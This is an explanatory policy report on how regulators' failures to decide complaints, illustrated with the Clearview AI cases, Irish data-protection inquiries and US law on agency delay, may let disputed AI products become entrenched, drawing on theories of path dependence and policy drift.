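# How regulatory non-decisions turn contested AI deployments into accepted practice

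## What a regulatory non-decision is

A regulatory non-decision is a regulator's failure to uphold or reject a complaint, or to finish an inquiry, while the disputed practice continues. The term covers both intentional delay and delay caused by a lack of staff. Non-decisions matter for artificial intelligence because most AI products reach the public without prior approval. A company releases a chatbot or a face-search tool, people object, and a data protection authority or consumer agency must then decide whether the product is lawful. The product normally stays on the market in the meantime, so the company can keep finding customers even if the decision takes five years.

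Disputed uses of AI may become ordinary without anyone ever approving them, until nobody is in a position to stop them. This is plausible but hard to test, partly because "the regulator did nothing" can describe several quite different situations.

### Where a complaint can stall

On 27 May 2021, privacy groups complained about Clearview AI to the data protection authorities of France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom (Fortune, 2021). Clearview is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police. A customer uploads a picture of someone and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The groups alleged that these practices broke the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Clearview said it did not operate in the EU.

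A complaint like this can stall at five points. The regulator may never acknowledge it. This leaves the least trace, because the only record may be in the complainant's own files. The regulator may also acknowledge the complaint but open no inquiry, which is routine in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which received a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, treats complaints as leads and does not settle them individually.

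If an inquiry does open, it may have no visible end. In September 2024, the Data Protection Commission (2024), the Irish regulator that supervises many of the large American technology companies for the whole EU, opened an inquiry into whether Google had met any duty to assess privacy risks before using Europeans' personal data to develop its PaLM 2 language model. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* lists another inquiry, into the use of personal data from the social network X to train generative AI. Such inquiries can take years. In September 2026, the regulator fined Google more than €400 million over complaints dating as far back as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). That case was not about AI, and it did end, but for most of those eight years an outsider could not have known whether it would.

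Informal talks are a fourth place where a decision can stall. According to Mondaq's summary, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded 2,357 formal complaints in 2024 and resolved 8,418 cases amicably. An amicable settlement may give the complainant everything they asked for, but it produces no ruling that others can rely on. The DPC also talks to companies directly, which it calls supervision. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews this practice. These contacts over AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2025, and Meta's plan to train AI on its users' posts went through such talks. On 4 December 2026, the *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) disclosed recent discussions with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models. Supervision may well improve a product before launch, which a slow inquiry cannot do, but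 on its own it does not publicly settle whether the product is lawful.

The Clearview complaints got past every point except the last, enforcement. noyb, an Austrian privacy group and one of the complainants, counts roughly €100 million in fines from the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities, a finding of illegality in Austria, and several bans. It says Clearview ignored all these decisions without challenging any, because the authorities found no way to enforce them against a firm in the United States. noyb is a party to the dispute, and was frustrated enough to file a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, which could expose Clearview's executives to jail (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025).

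Companies with offices in Europe cannot vanish like that, but they can delay paying, because Irish data protection fines fall due only after a court confirms them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the regulator has levied about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies have paid barely €20 million.

### What falls inside the definition

An unenforced ruling is not, strictly, a non-decision. The French and Italian authorities, for example, published decisions fining Clearview. Such cases are closely related to non-decisions because the system keeps running either way. They are also useful for analysis because nobody can reasonably mistake a fine for permission, so anything Clearview gained after the fines cannot be attributed to official silence.

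A reasoned refusal and a formal clearance both close the file. In a reasoned refusal, the regulator rejects the complaint and explains why, which gives the complainant a decision to challenge in court. A formal clearance goes further because the regulator finds the practice lawful, and the company can show that finding to customers and investors.

A deliberate choice to wait is harder to classify. If a regulator announces that it will hold a complaint until a court has ruled on a related point, it has made a decision about timing, with reasons that people can challenge. The delay is not a non-decision while those reasons hold, but it becomes one if the court rules and the regulator still does nothing. A non-decision can also be intentional, as when an official deliberately leaves a file untouched and tells nobody.

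The practice must also continue while the case is undecided. Regulators can sometimes impose an interim measure, a temporary order that restricts a practice until they decide the case. Gerke reports in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that the Irish regulator temporarily barred X from using third parties' data to train its Grok model. Under an order like that, delay hurts the company more than it hurts the people who complained, and the practice cannot spread while the case is pending.

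### Two older accounts of doing nothing

The term "non-decision" comes from American political science, where it had a narrower meaning. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz introduced it in 1962–63, in a dispute over who held power in American towns. Their opponents studied the decisions that town governments made and asked who had got their way. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) replied that this approach missed another side of power, "the practice of limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues". They took an example from a study of a small town called Springdale. School administrators there had real grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. They therefore kept quiet, and nobody had to turn them down.

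Bachrach and Baratz expressly distinguish nondecision-making from "deciding not to act or deciding not to decide", which is close to what a stalling regulator does. On their account, a complaint that has reached a regulator has already got past nondecision-making, so the regulatory sense of the word begins roughly where theirs ends. Their sense still covers cases that never appear in a complaint file, such as a job applicant who doesn't complain because she never learns that software screened out her application.

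Wolfinger (1971) sharply attacked the idea in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*. He pointed out that no scholar, including those who proposed the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, and argued that the necessary data were hard or impossible to get. He was scathing about a looser definition that Bachrach and Baratz adopted in 1970, which he thought counted every win by a decision-maker as a nondecision. The regulatory version avoids the worst of these problems because researchers can identify the complaint and its date, the regulator, the system in use, and whether there was a ruling. It is still hard to show that the lack of a ruling changed anything.

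In *Inaction and public policy*, McConnell and ’t Hart (2019) ask why policymakers do nothing and distinguish five types of inaction. Each type is illustrated below with an AI example, though the one for ideological inaction is invented.

| Type of inaction | Why nothing happens | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated | Officials choose not to act, or not to act yet | A regulator holds talks with companies about AI agents and puts off any formal ruling |
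| Ideological | Officials believe the matter is not the state's business | An agency ignores complaints about hiring software because its heads trust competition to weed out bad tools |
| Imposed | Powerful people or institutions stand in the way | A British tribunal held in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction over its case against Clearview |
| Reluctant | The tools or the money are missing | European authorities have found no means of enforcing their fines against Clearview |
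| Inadvertent | Officials do not see the problem | Clearview built its database largely out of sight until the New York Times exposed it in 2020 |

Clearview fills three of the five rows, so the types describe moments in a case better than they describe whole cases. The British episode also fits its row imperfectly. McConnell and ’t Hart have in mind officials who resign themselves to being blocked, but the UK's Information Commissioner kept pursuing Clearview. The Commissioner fined the company more than £7.5 million in May 2022, lost before the tribunal in 2023, and won a partial reversal in October 2025. Clearview appealed, and on 19 October 2026, more than five years after the complaint, the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on whether the Commissioner had the power to act at all (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

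McConnell and ’t Hart concede that motives are often open to dispute, and the Irish regulator would presumably describe its talks with companies as action. Distinguishing the types is still useful because they need different remedies. A bigger budget helps an agency that lacks investigators, but not one whose leaders think the complaint isn't their responsibility.

### What "accepted" means

In this report, an accepted practice is a use of AI that is widespread, imitated by rivals, officially permitted, or approved of by the public. One of these is enough, though they often occur together.

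Whether Clearview has become accepted depends on the measure of acceptance. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photographs, and noyb reports that Walmart and Bank of America have used its software, as have police forces. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* also discusses PimEyes, another face-search service, though the existence of both doesn't show that either company copied the other. But several authorities in the EU have ruled against Clearview, and only surveys could show whether the public approves of it. Anyone who claims that non-decisions lead to acceptance therefore has to specify which measure they are using.

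### The claim and its rival

The claim that non-decisions help turn disputed uses of AI into accepted ones has four links:

1. Use of the system grows while the file is open.
2. Growth makes stopping the system costlier.
3. Courts, firms, buyers or legislators read the regulator's silence as permission.
4. Law or custom then ratifies the practice.

The second link is a case of entrenchment, which means that a practice becomes more expensive, or more legally or politically difficult, to stop over time. For example, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business. As a litigant, Clearview has a strong incentive to say this, and a judge or minister may not be swayed much by a loss that would fall on the company. The link is much stronger when others have reorganized around the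 system, such as a police force that has closed its older identification unit or a hospital that has retrained its staff.

The full sequence is less likely than its individual steps make it seem. To use made-up numbers, if each of four steps occurred in seven cases out of ten, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would be completed in only about a quarter of cases. Not every step is necessary, since a legislature might ratify a practice simply because millions of people depend on it, even if nobody had taken silence for consent. Still, evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. The first step, growth in use, is by far the easiest to document but proves the least, because use of most successful software grows in any given year, whether or not anyone complains.

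A rival explanation is that people would have accepted useful products anyway. On this view, a chatbot spreads because it writes decent emails, and an open case in Dublin or Washington has no effect on its acceptance. This explanation can also account for the delay, since regulators find it awkward to rule against a popular product and hard to judge a new one. Delay and acceptance may therefore occur together because popularity and novelty cause both.

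Both sides tend to overlook that a prompt decision might have cleared the product, which would have brought acceptance sooner and with a firmer basis. The claim therefore needs cases in which a timely decision would probably have stopped or changed the practice. Clearview is an awkward case, at least in Europe, because regulators repeatedly ruled against it and it carried on. This suggests that a ruling without enforcement may do little more than no ruling.

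The two explanations make different predictions. If delay matters, similar products should fare differently where one regulator acted early and another did not act. If usefulness is what counts, they should fare about the same, and a product that an early order drove off the market should come back once the order lapses.

No single kind of evidence covers all four links. Theory can explain why a deployment would become harder to stop as it grows, but not how often this happens. Statutes and judgments show whether a court must count years of official tolerance in a company's favor, which bears on the third and fourth links. Backlog figures show how many files stay open and for how long, but not what the companies did in the meantime. A case history can date every link and put them in order. However, the available case histories are a biased sample, because people seldom write about disputed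 products that failed while the regulator delayed.

Cases in which a regulator or court did decide come closest to the missing comparison, but they aren't a fair sample either, since officials may choose cases they expect to win. Experiments can isolate the effect of regulatory silence on what people believe, but the volunteers are rarely judges or procurement officers. The histories of older products are complete, so the fourth link can be observed. But most of those products were physical goods that spread through shops over years or decades, whereas a software company can release a new feature to a billion people in a week.

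## Theories of how delay entrenches a practice

The second of the four links between an unanswered complaint and an accepted practice is that a system becomes harder to stop as its use grows. This link has attracted the most theory. Economists developed much of it in the 1980s while studying typewriters, railways and video recorders, and political scientists then extended it to laws and public programs. Hardly any of them were thinking about slow regulators, so some parts of the theory may not apply to regulatory delay.

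### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked what happens when two technologies compete and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. He published the best-known version of his model in 1989. In the model, people arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B.

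Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces the payoffs from the 1989 version. Before anyone has adopted either technology, a user who prefers B values it at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose. If A has 50 adopters and B has 40, this user gets 13 from A and 14 from B, and picks B. If A has 80 adopters and B has 50, the user gets 16 from A and 15 from B, and picks A despite preferring B.

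Newcomers who prefer B switch to A once A leads by more than 20 adopters, because their preference is worth 2 and each adopter in the lead is worth 0.1. The general rule in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* is that this threshold equals the strength of the preference divided by the value of one more adopter. Beyond the threshold, every newcomer chooses A, so its lead can only grow, which Arthur calls lock-in.

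Before that point, the lead moves up and down at random because each new adopter is equally likely to prefer either technology. With these numbers, the market locks in after a little over 400 choices on average. A and B start with even chances, but if A happens to get 10 adopters ahead, its chance of winning rises to about three in four.

Arthur concluded that timing is decisive for policy, because a small subsidy for B can change the outcome while the race is close but has no effect after lock-in. In the example, bringing back the people who prefer B takes a subsidy of just over 1 per user when A leads by 30, and more than 98 when A leads by 1,000.

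Suppose A is a face-search tool built from photographs copied without permission, and B is one built from photographs that people agreed to supply. Whichever tool is ahead when someone complains, each month without a decision lets its lead grow. Nothing in the model makes A, the disputed product, the likely winner, although a company that doesn't stop to ask for permission may well launch first.

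A regulator can also move everyone at once, which a subsidy can't. Someone who switches from A to B alone loses the benefit of sharing a system with A's other users, but if an order moves everyone to B together, they keep that benefit. In Arthur's numbers, the people who always preferred B would end up 2 better off and the people who preferred A would end up 2 worse off, however many users there were. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives the example of Britain's change to metric units, which the government could coordinate far more easily than a market could, though he adds that the cost of switching was fairly low. The model therefore better explains why a rival company struggles to dislodge a popular product than why a regulator with the power to ban it would.

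### Harm averted against the cost of removal

A second illustration, with invented numbers, adds a regulator. Each user of a disputed system causes 5 units of harm to other people. A ban would prevent that harm but cause 3 units of disruption per user. The regulator bans the system if the harm prevented exceeds the disruption. The table compares disruption that stays at 3 units per user with disruption that rises by 1 unit per user each year.

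| Years undecided | Users | Harm averted | Removal cost at a constant 3 per user | Removal cost rising by 1 per user a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 6,000,000 |

If a ban's disruption per user stays constant, the regulator should ban the system in every year, because a thousandfold increase in users raises the total disruption and the harm prevented in the same proportion. If the disruption per user rises over time, the two are equal after two years, and after three the ban does more damage than it prevents. This would have happened at the same time if the system had stayed at 1,000 users, so the growth in users isn't the cause.

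Delay entrenches a system only if the removal cost per user rises relative to the harm, or if the people who would lose from removal become better organized than the people who would gain. A regulator facing a hundred million users has a bigger problem than one facing a thousand, but not necessarily a weaker case for acting. User numbers alone therefore don't prove that a product has become too big to stop, although people often cite them as proof.

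Several things could make AI harder for each user to give up over time. Staff who spend two years checking a machine's translations may lose the habit of translating from scratch, and their employer may hire people who never had it. Customers also discard the alternative, for example by canceling the old software license or no longer maintaining the paper archive. Integration into other products may have the largest effect. If a hospital's scheduling, billing and record-keeping programs all send requests to one language model, an order against that model breaks all three programs, even though their makers did nothing wrong.

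Some of these costs can also fall. A person who loses access to one chatbot can often switch to another, and many business programs let the customer replace one company's model with another's. As substitutes improve, the removal cost per user may drop while a complaint is pending. Harm per user may also rise, for example if each new customer pays for the collection of more photographs. A stand-alone chatbot is therefore probably less entrenched than one would expect from its number of users, while a little-known scoring tool inside a benefits agency could be much more entrenched. Users would find it harder to adapt to an order against a whole practice, such as training on personal data without consent, because it may remove the substitutes as well.

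Better organization can entrench a practice even if the real costs don't change. In the example with constant costs, a ban averts 5 units of harm for every 3 units of disruption. Officials will still leave the system alone if they give disruption more than about 1.67 times the weight they give harm. Lobbying can produce such a weighting. A vendor and its largest customers are few, know one another and each have a lot of money at stake, while the people whose faces are in a database are numerous and scattered, and most don't know they are in it. Delay gives the vendor time to collect revenue, hire lobbyists and sign up customers who will speak on its behalf, but it does little for the people in the database.

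### Increasing returns in politics

Pierson, a political scientist then at Harvard, defined path dependence narrowly, as a process in which each step down a path makes further steps more likely because leaving becomes harder. He took from Arthur four conditions that produce this effect: large set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that come true because people back the likely winner. He argued that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are.

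An insurer that screens claims with AI might meet all four conditions. It has paid to connect the system to its records, its staff have learned which results to distrust, the repair shops it deals with submit their estimates in the format the system needs, and everyone expects other insurers to follow.

Competition and learning can move a market off a bad path, but Pierson thinks both are weaker in politics. Nobody can set up a competing data protection authority to attract dissatisfied complainants. Officials also find it hard to learn from mistakes because political results are slow to appear, ambiguous and hard to trace to one decision.

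Short time horizons give regulators another reason to delay. Pierson recounts that David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, reportedly declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Regulators face a similar incentive. A commissioner who bans a popular AI tool hears from angry users within the week, but any benefit may appear only under a successor and will mostly be prevented harms, which nobody notices.

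Political institutions also have a strong bias toward the status quo. Their designers often make rules hard to change, partly to bind opponents who may later hold office. Pierson treats this as a general source of inertia, but which side it helps in a regulatory dispute depends on the legal default. Deadlock helps the company if a product may stay on sale until a regulator forbids it, but keeps the product off the market if the law requires approval before sale, as it does for new medicines. Much of AI companies' advantage from delay comes from being allowed to sell until a regulator objects, and a legislature could in principle change that default without making any regulator faster.

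Pierson also connects positive feedback with the dispute over nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz began. Early winners can use their authority to change the rules in their own favor, and over the years their opponents may stop fighting because they expect to lose, even though they still disagree. Complaint figures can therefore be a misleading measure of public opinion. If complaints about face search fall by half over five years, people may have come to like it, or they may have noticed that complaining achieves nothing.

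Pierson's article is mainly theoretical, and the evidence he cites shows persistence more clearly than it explains it. For example, he reports Theda Skocpol's research on 58 American voluntary associations, nearly all of which had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. They may have lasted because members had too much to lose by leaving, or simply because members still found them worthwhile. Either explanation could also apply to a chatbot that stays popular through a long investigation.

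### Policy drift

Policy drift concerns the rule that is supposed to stop a practice, whereas the theories so far concern how the practice itself becomes harder to stop. A rule drifts when its wording stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances have changed. For example, if a legislature sets the minimum wage in dollars and doesn't update it, inflation reduces its real value every year without a vote.

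Jacob Hacker, an American political scientist, used the idea in a 2004 article on the American welfare state. Congress had repealed few of the major social programs, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, because jobs, families and medical costs had changed and opponents had blocked attempts to update the programs. Hacker argued that politicians who could never have won a vote to cut a program could get some of the same result by preventing any vote.

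Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen included drift among five kinds of gradual institutional change in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where defenders of the status quo can easily block a new rule and officials have wide discretion in interpreting or enforcing the old one.

Both conditions seem common in AI regulation. The GDPR, for instance, requires companies to have a lawful basis for using personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, years before chatbots trained on much of the public internet reached the market. Amending it requires agreement among EU institutions that often disagree, and national authorities have considerable freedom to choose which cases to pursue first. If companies train on people's posts for years and no authority rules on whether they have a lawful basis, the regulation protects people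 less than it used to, even though its text hasn't changed.

Drift by itself doesn't make a practice irreversible. A regulator can start enforcing a neglected rule at any time, and if customers can replace the product cheaply, the rule may recover most of its force. Drift leads to entrenchment when people invest in the practice while the rule goes unenforced, so the removal cost per user matters here too.

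### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to study official inaction by comparing places. It examines Gary and East Chicago, two neighboring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations. East Chicago adopted an air pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. The air was similarly dirty in both cities, so the severity of the problem could not easily explain the 13-year gap.

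Crenson attributed the difference between the two cities to the distribution of power. U.S. Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, and a strong party organization ran the city's politics. In East Chicago, several companies shared economic influence, and the city had no comparable party organization when it passed its ordinance. U.S. Steel did not need to campaign against pollution control in Gary. Its executives avoided taking a clear position, and local politicians, who knew how much the city depended on the company, did not press the issue. Using interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, Crenson also found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

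The design is valuable because it compares two governments that faced similar problems but acted at different times. The case also fits the second route to entrenchment, since those who stood to lose from regulation were more concentrated in Gary. However, Crenson studied an issue that struggled to reach the political agenda, which is closer to the original meaning of nondecision than to a complaint pending with a regulator. Gary also did eventually act, so its 13 years of inaction prolonged the pollution but didn't create a permanent right to pollute without regulation.

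Wolfinger published his attack on the study of nondecisions in the same year. He objected that data were hard to get, that even the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions, and that the concept rested on unrealistic assumptions about political life. The objection applies to Gary, where residents may have cared more about steel jobs than clean air. A researcher who attributes the inaction to the company's power is guessing at what residents would have wanted under other conditions.

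Crenson's comparison is a partial reply. East Chicago also depended on steel, so steel jobs can't be the whole explanation. But two cities always differ in more ways than a researcher can list, and the 51-city survey shows only a correlation between industry's reputation and inattention to pollution, which could have other causes. A formal complaint to a regulator removes some of the guesswork, but it doesn't show how many others agreed or what the regulator would have ordered if it had decided in time.

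### How often lock-in is harmful and avoidable

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists, raised a different problem in 1995. They accept that early choices often have lasting effects, but deny that this usually shows anything has gone wrong. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** An early choice has lasting effects, but the result is no worse than the alternatives. A country has to drive on one side of the road, and either will do.
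- **Second degree:** The result turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when the choice was made.
- **Third degree:** The result is worse, and people knew or could have known enough to avoid it by some feasible means.

Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the third degree a real failure, and they argue that it requires quite special conditions. They dispute another of Arthur's examples, in which technology A starts with a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B is better for a large population, but each newcomer looks only at the current payoff and picks A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that someone who owned B and could foresee these payoffs would pay people to adopt it. With Arthur's numbers, the owner would have to spend about 63 units on the first twenty users. After that, B would attract users without a subsidy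 and the owner could raise the price.

They also re-examined the standard cases. Sony introduced its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but this head start did not produce lock-in. When RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, VHS overtook Betamax within months, largely because its bigger cassette allowed longer recordings.

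The QWERTY keyboard example has also weakened. In 1983 Arthur repeated a report that typists were 35% faster on the Dvorak layout. As Puffert recounts, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the boldest claims about Dvorak's speed rested on dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put the advantage at 2–6%. Puffert prefers an estimate of about 10%, but agrees that the cost of switching seems to outweigh the benefit.

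Defenders of path dependence have several replies. Puffert stresses that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new, so the conditions for second-degree path dependence are common. Its effects can still be large and harmful, even when the outcome was unavoidable. He also points out that the scheme of degrees concerns total wealth and largely leaves out who wins and who loses, which is often what a dispute is about.

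His strongest example is the small coal wagon that British railways kept using until the mid-20th century. According to research by Peter Scott that Puffert cites, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other private owners held many of the old wagons, and older rules required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay high compensation. The railways could not recover enough of the savings to justify replacing the wagons, which survived until the government nationalized both industries after the Second World War. A regulation that once protected wagon owners had made their wagons more expensive to remove. Puffert concedes that even this may not count as third-degree path dependence, because Scott did not ask whether changing the rules earlier would have been worth the trouble.

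Pierson replies that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on patents, property rights and capital markets to help the better option prevail, and that politics has no good equivalents. In a dictionary entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets lock in inferior options, but acknowledged that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

Disputed AI products fall between the two settings. They have owners, many of them rich enough to buy early users, so Arthur's assumption that nobody owns or promotes the technologies fits them badly. If the only question were whether customers had chosen the best chatbot, Liebowitz and Margolis would probably be right. But the people who complain are often not customers. Someone whose photograph is in a face-search database has nothing to sell to the company's users, and millions of such people can't realistically pool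 their money to pay for a less intrusive product. The market remedy is weakest when the harm falls on outsiders, and those are the cases people tend to take to a regulator.

The three degrees are still a useful check on claims about delay. A complaint is an allegation, and a regulator that leaves one undecided for five years may have needed much of that time to find out whether it was true. If the product then proves harmful, critics will call the harm avoidable because somebody had warned the regulator. David Collingridge described the regulator's dilemma in 1980, when he argued that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do. Delay is a third-degree failure only if the regulator had, or could have obtained with little effort, enough evidence to act while removing the product was still practical. A file that sat unread for three years would meet that test much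 more easily than one that investigators worked on throughout.

### Path dependence in AI governance

Writers on AI have begun to apply these ideas. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a policy paper from the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, Paz (2025) argues that AI operates inside complex systems in which companies, users and institutions keep adapting to one another and to regulation. Market dominance, dependence on infrastructure and institutional routine can make a course hard or impossible to reverse, so the timing of regulation matters as much as its content. Paz recommends that governments treat rules as experiments, simulate their effects first and revise them as evidence comes in.

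Paz argues for path dependence in AI from general properties of complex systems, without measuring whether any AI product became harder to remove while a regulator waited. Paz also doesn't separate growth in the number of users from growth in the cost of removal per user, and that distinction determines whether waiting reverses the balance. The conclusion may well be right, but citing it as evidence that delay entrenches AI would be circular.

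Researchers could test the economic case for entrenchment by surveying the same hospitals, police forces or insurers each year. The survey would ask how long they would need to replace a particular system, what it would cost them, and whether they still had staff who could do the work without it. Researchers could then compare systems facing an open complaint with similar systems that a regulator had promptly cleared or restricted. If the replacement cost per user stayed flat, the economic case would be in doubt, however fast the number of users had grown. They would need to measure lobbying separately, because companies can make a ban politically difficult even when their customers could replace the product in a week.

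## What the law lets regulators leave undecided, and what delay does to later cases

A system can become entrenched during a delay only if nobody makes the regulator decide. In the United States, a complainant can almost never force a decision. In the EU, a complainant can in principle, and in the United Kingdom, a complainant can demand an answer but not a thorough investigation. A long delay can also affect later cases by making some penalties unavailable or exempting a product from a new law.

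### When an American agency can ignore a complaint

American law by default gives regulators enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which apparent breaches of the law they pursue. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), began when prisoners facing execution in Texas and Oklahoma petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argued that nobody had tested or approved the drugs in lethal injections for that purpose, so the FDA should put warnings on the labels, seize supplies from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued. All nine justices ruled against them, and eight endorsed a general presumption that courts cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

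One of Justice William Rehnquist's reasons was that an agency has to judge whether someone broke the law, whether it would win, and whether its money would do more good elsewhere, and it knows more about these questions than judges do. Another was that an agency that does nothing isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property, which courts usually protect people from. This second reason is weaker when a private company causes the harm. The state isn't coercing a woman whose face is in a search database, but she has still lost something the law may have promised her.

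Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. Under one labor statute, for example, the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a union member's complaint about an election and sue if there is probable cause to believe someone broke the rules. The justices also left open whether courts could step in when an agency wrongly thinks it has no jurisdiction, or when it has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abandons its duties.

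These exceptions make silence the safest course for an agency. If officials reply that they have no authority over chatbots, the complainant can contest that legal claim in court, but if they never reply, there is almost nothing to contest.

### How late is too late

An agency that opens a matter and then stalls is more open to legal challenge than one that never opens it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies work, requires agencies to conclude matters within a reasonable time and lets courts compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

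The usual test comes from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. It was decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the cases against agencies. In 1979, consumer groups asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) whether the telephone company AT&T had earned too much the year before. AT&T was allowed to earn a return of up to 10%, and its actual return was between 9.89% and 10.22%, depending on the method of calculation. The FCC collected comments until the end of 1979 and then did nothing for almost five years. It told a congressman to expect a staff recommendation in the fall of 1981, then in the summer of 1984, and missed both dates.

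The judges drew six factors from earlier cases:

1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
2. If Congress has set a timetable, it helps define what is reasonable.
3. Delay is harder to excuse when health and welfare are at stake than in purely economic matters.
4. Courts should consider what other, perhaps more important, work the agency would have to put off.
5. They should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
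6. A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency did nothing improper.

The judges never decided whether five years was too long. After the groups sued, the FCC promised to settle the earnings question by 30 November 1984 and a related dispute by the following June, and the court kept the case open to make sure it did. The lawsuit worked without a ruling on the delay, but only because the FCC had a pending matter that it admitted it had to finish.

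The fourth factor can defeat a strong complaint. The D.C. Circuit (2003) heard a case from the Mashpee Wampanoag, a Massachusetts tribe waiting for federal recognition. Ten petitions were in the queue, six of which had waited at least five years, and government auditors thought it could take 15 years to clear them. A trial judge ordered officials to take up the tribe's petition immediately, but the appeals court set that order aside because moving one tribe forward would push others back. *Agency Delay*, a commentary on this case law, says that even decades can be reasonable if an agency lacks the resources for everything Congress has asked of it. On that view, Congress can make long delays lawful by underfunding an agency.

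Courts do sometimes force an agency to act. The D.C. Circuit (2008) ordered the FCC to explain the legal basis of a telephone-pricing rule by a fixed date or lose the rule. But the same court had sent the rule back for that explanation six years earlier, and few people with a new complaint can show that an agency has ignored a court's instruction. Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, call the *TRAC* factors "malleable and increasingly ineffective". They expect delays to grow as the second Trump administration cuts the federal workforce.

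A complainant must also show that the agency failed to take a discrete action that the law requires. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that courts can compel only such actions. An environmental group had argued that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress had told it to preserve. The law required the bureau to preserve the land but let it choose how, so the group lost. The *TRAC* factors therefore help only complainants who can first identify a specific legal duty.

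### An example: a complaint to the FTC about a chatbot

Suppose a parents' group complains to the FTC that a companion chatbot tells teenagers it is a licensed therapist. Four years later, the chatbot is still on sale and the group has heard nothing, so it sues the FTC.

The closest precedent is *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission* (2012), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained to the FTC in February 2010 about Google Buzz, a social network. The FTC investigated and, in October 2011, approved a binding settlement that limited how Google could share users' information. Three months later, Google announced that it would combine each user's data across its services. EPIC believed this would violate the settlement and asked the court to make the FTC enforce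 it.

Judge Amy Berman Jackson dismissed the case 16 days after EPIC filed it. EPIC relied on a provision under which anyone who violates an FTC order "shall" pay a penalty, but she read that as a duty on the violator, not the FTC. She added that EPIC's concerns about Google might well be legitimate. The D.C. Circuit (2012) found the answer so clear that it upheld her decision ten days later without a full hearing.

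The parents are in a weaker position than EPIC, which at least had a settlement to enforce. They can name a discrete action, such as bringing a case against the chatbot's maker, but no law requires the FTC to take it. A judge would probably dismiss their suit without considering how long they had waited.

If a judge did reach the *TRAC* factors, the third and fifth would favor the parents, because teenagers who need treatment may be relying on the chatbot. The second would not help them, since Congress has set no deadline. The FTC would respond to the fourth by listing the fraud cases its staff would have to set aside. Even if the parents won completely, the FTC would only have to make a decision, and it could decide to drop the matter.

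The group might do better to ask for a rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, the Supreme Court held five to four that courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule. Courts should review such refusals with great deference, but the agency must base its reasons on the statute it administers. So the parents could petition the FTC to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and the FTC would have to explain any refusal.

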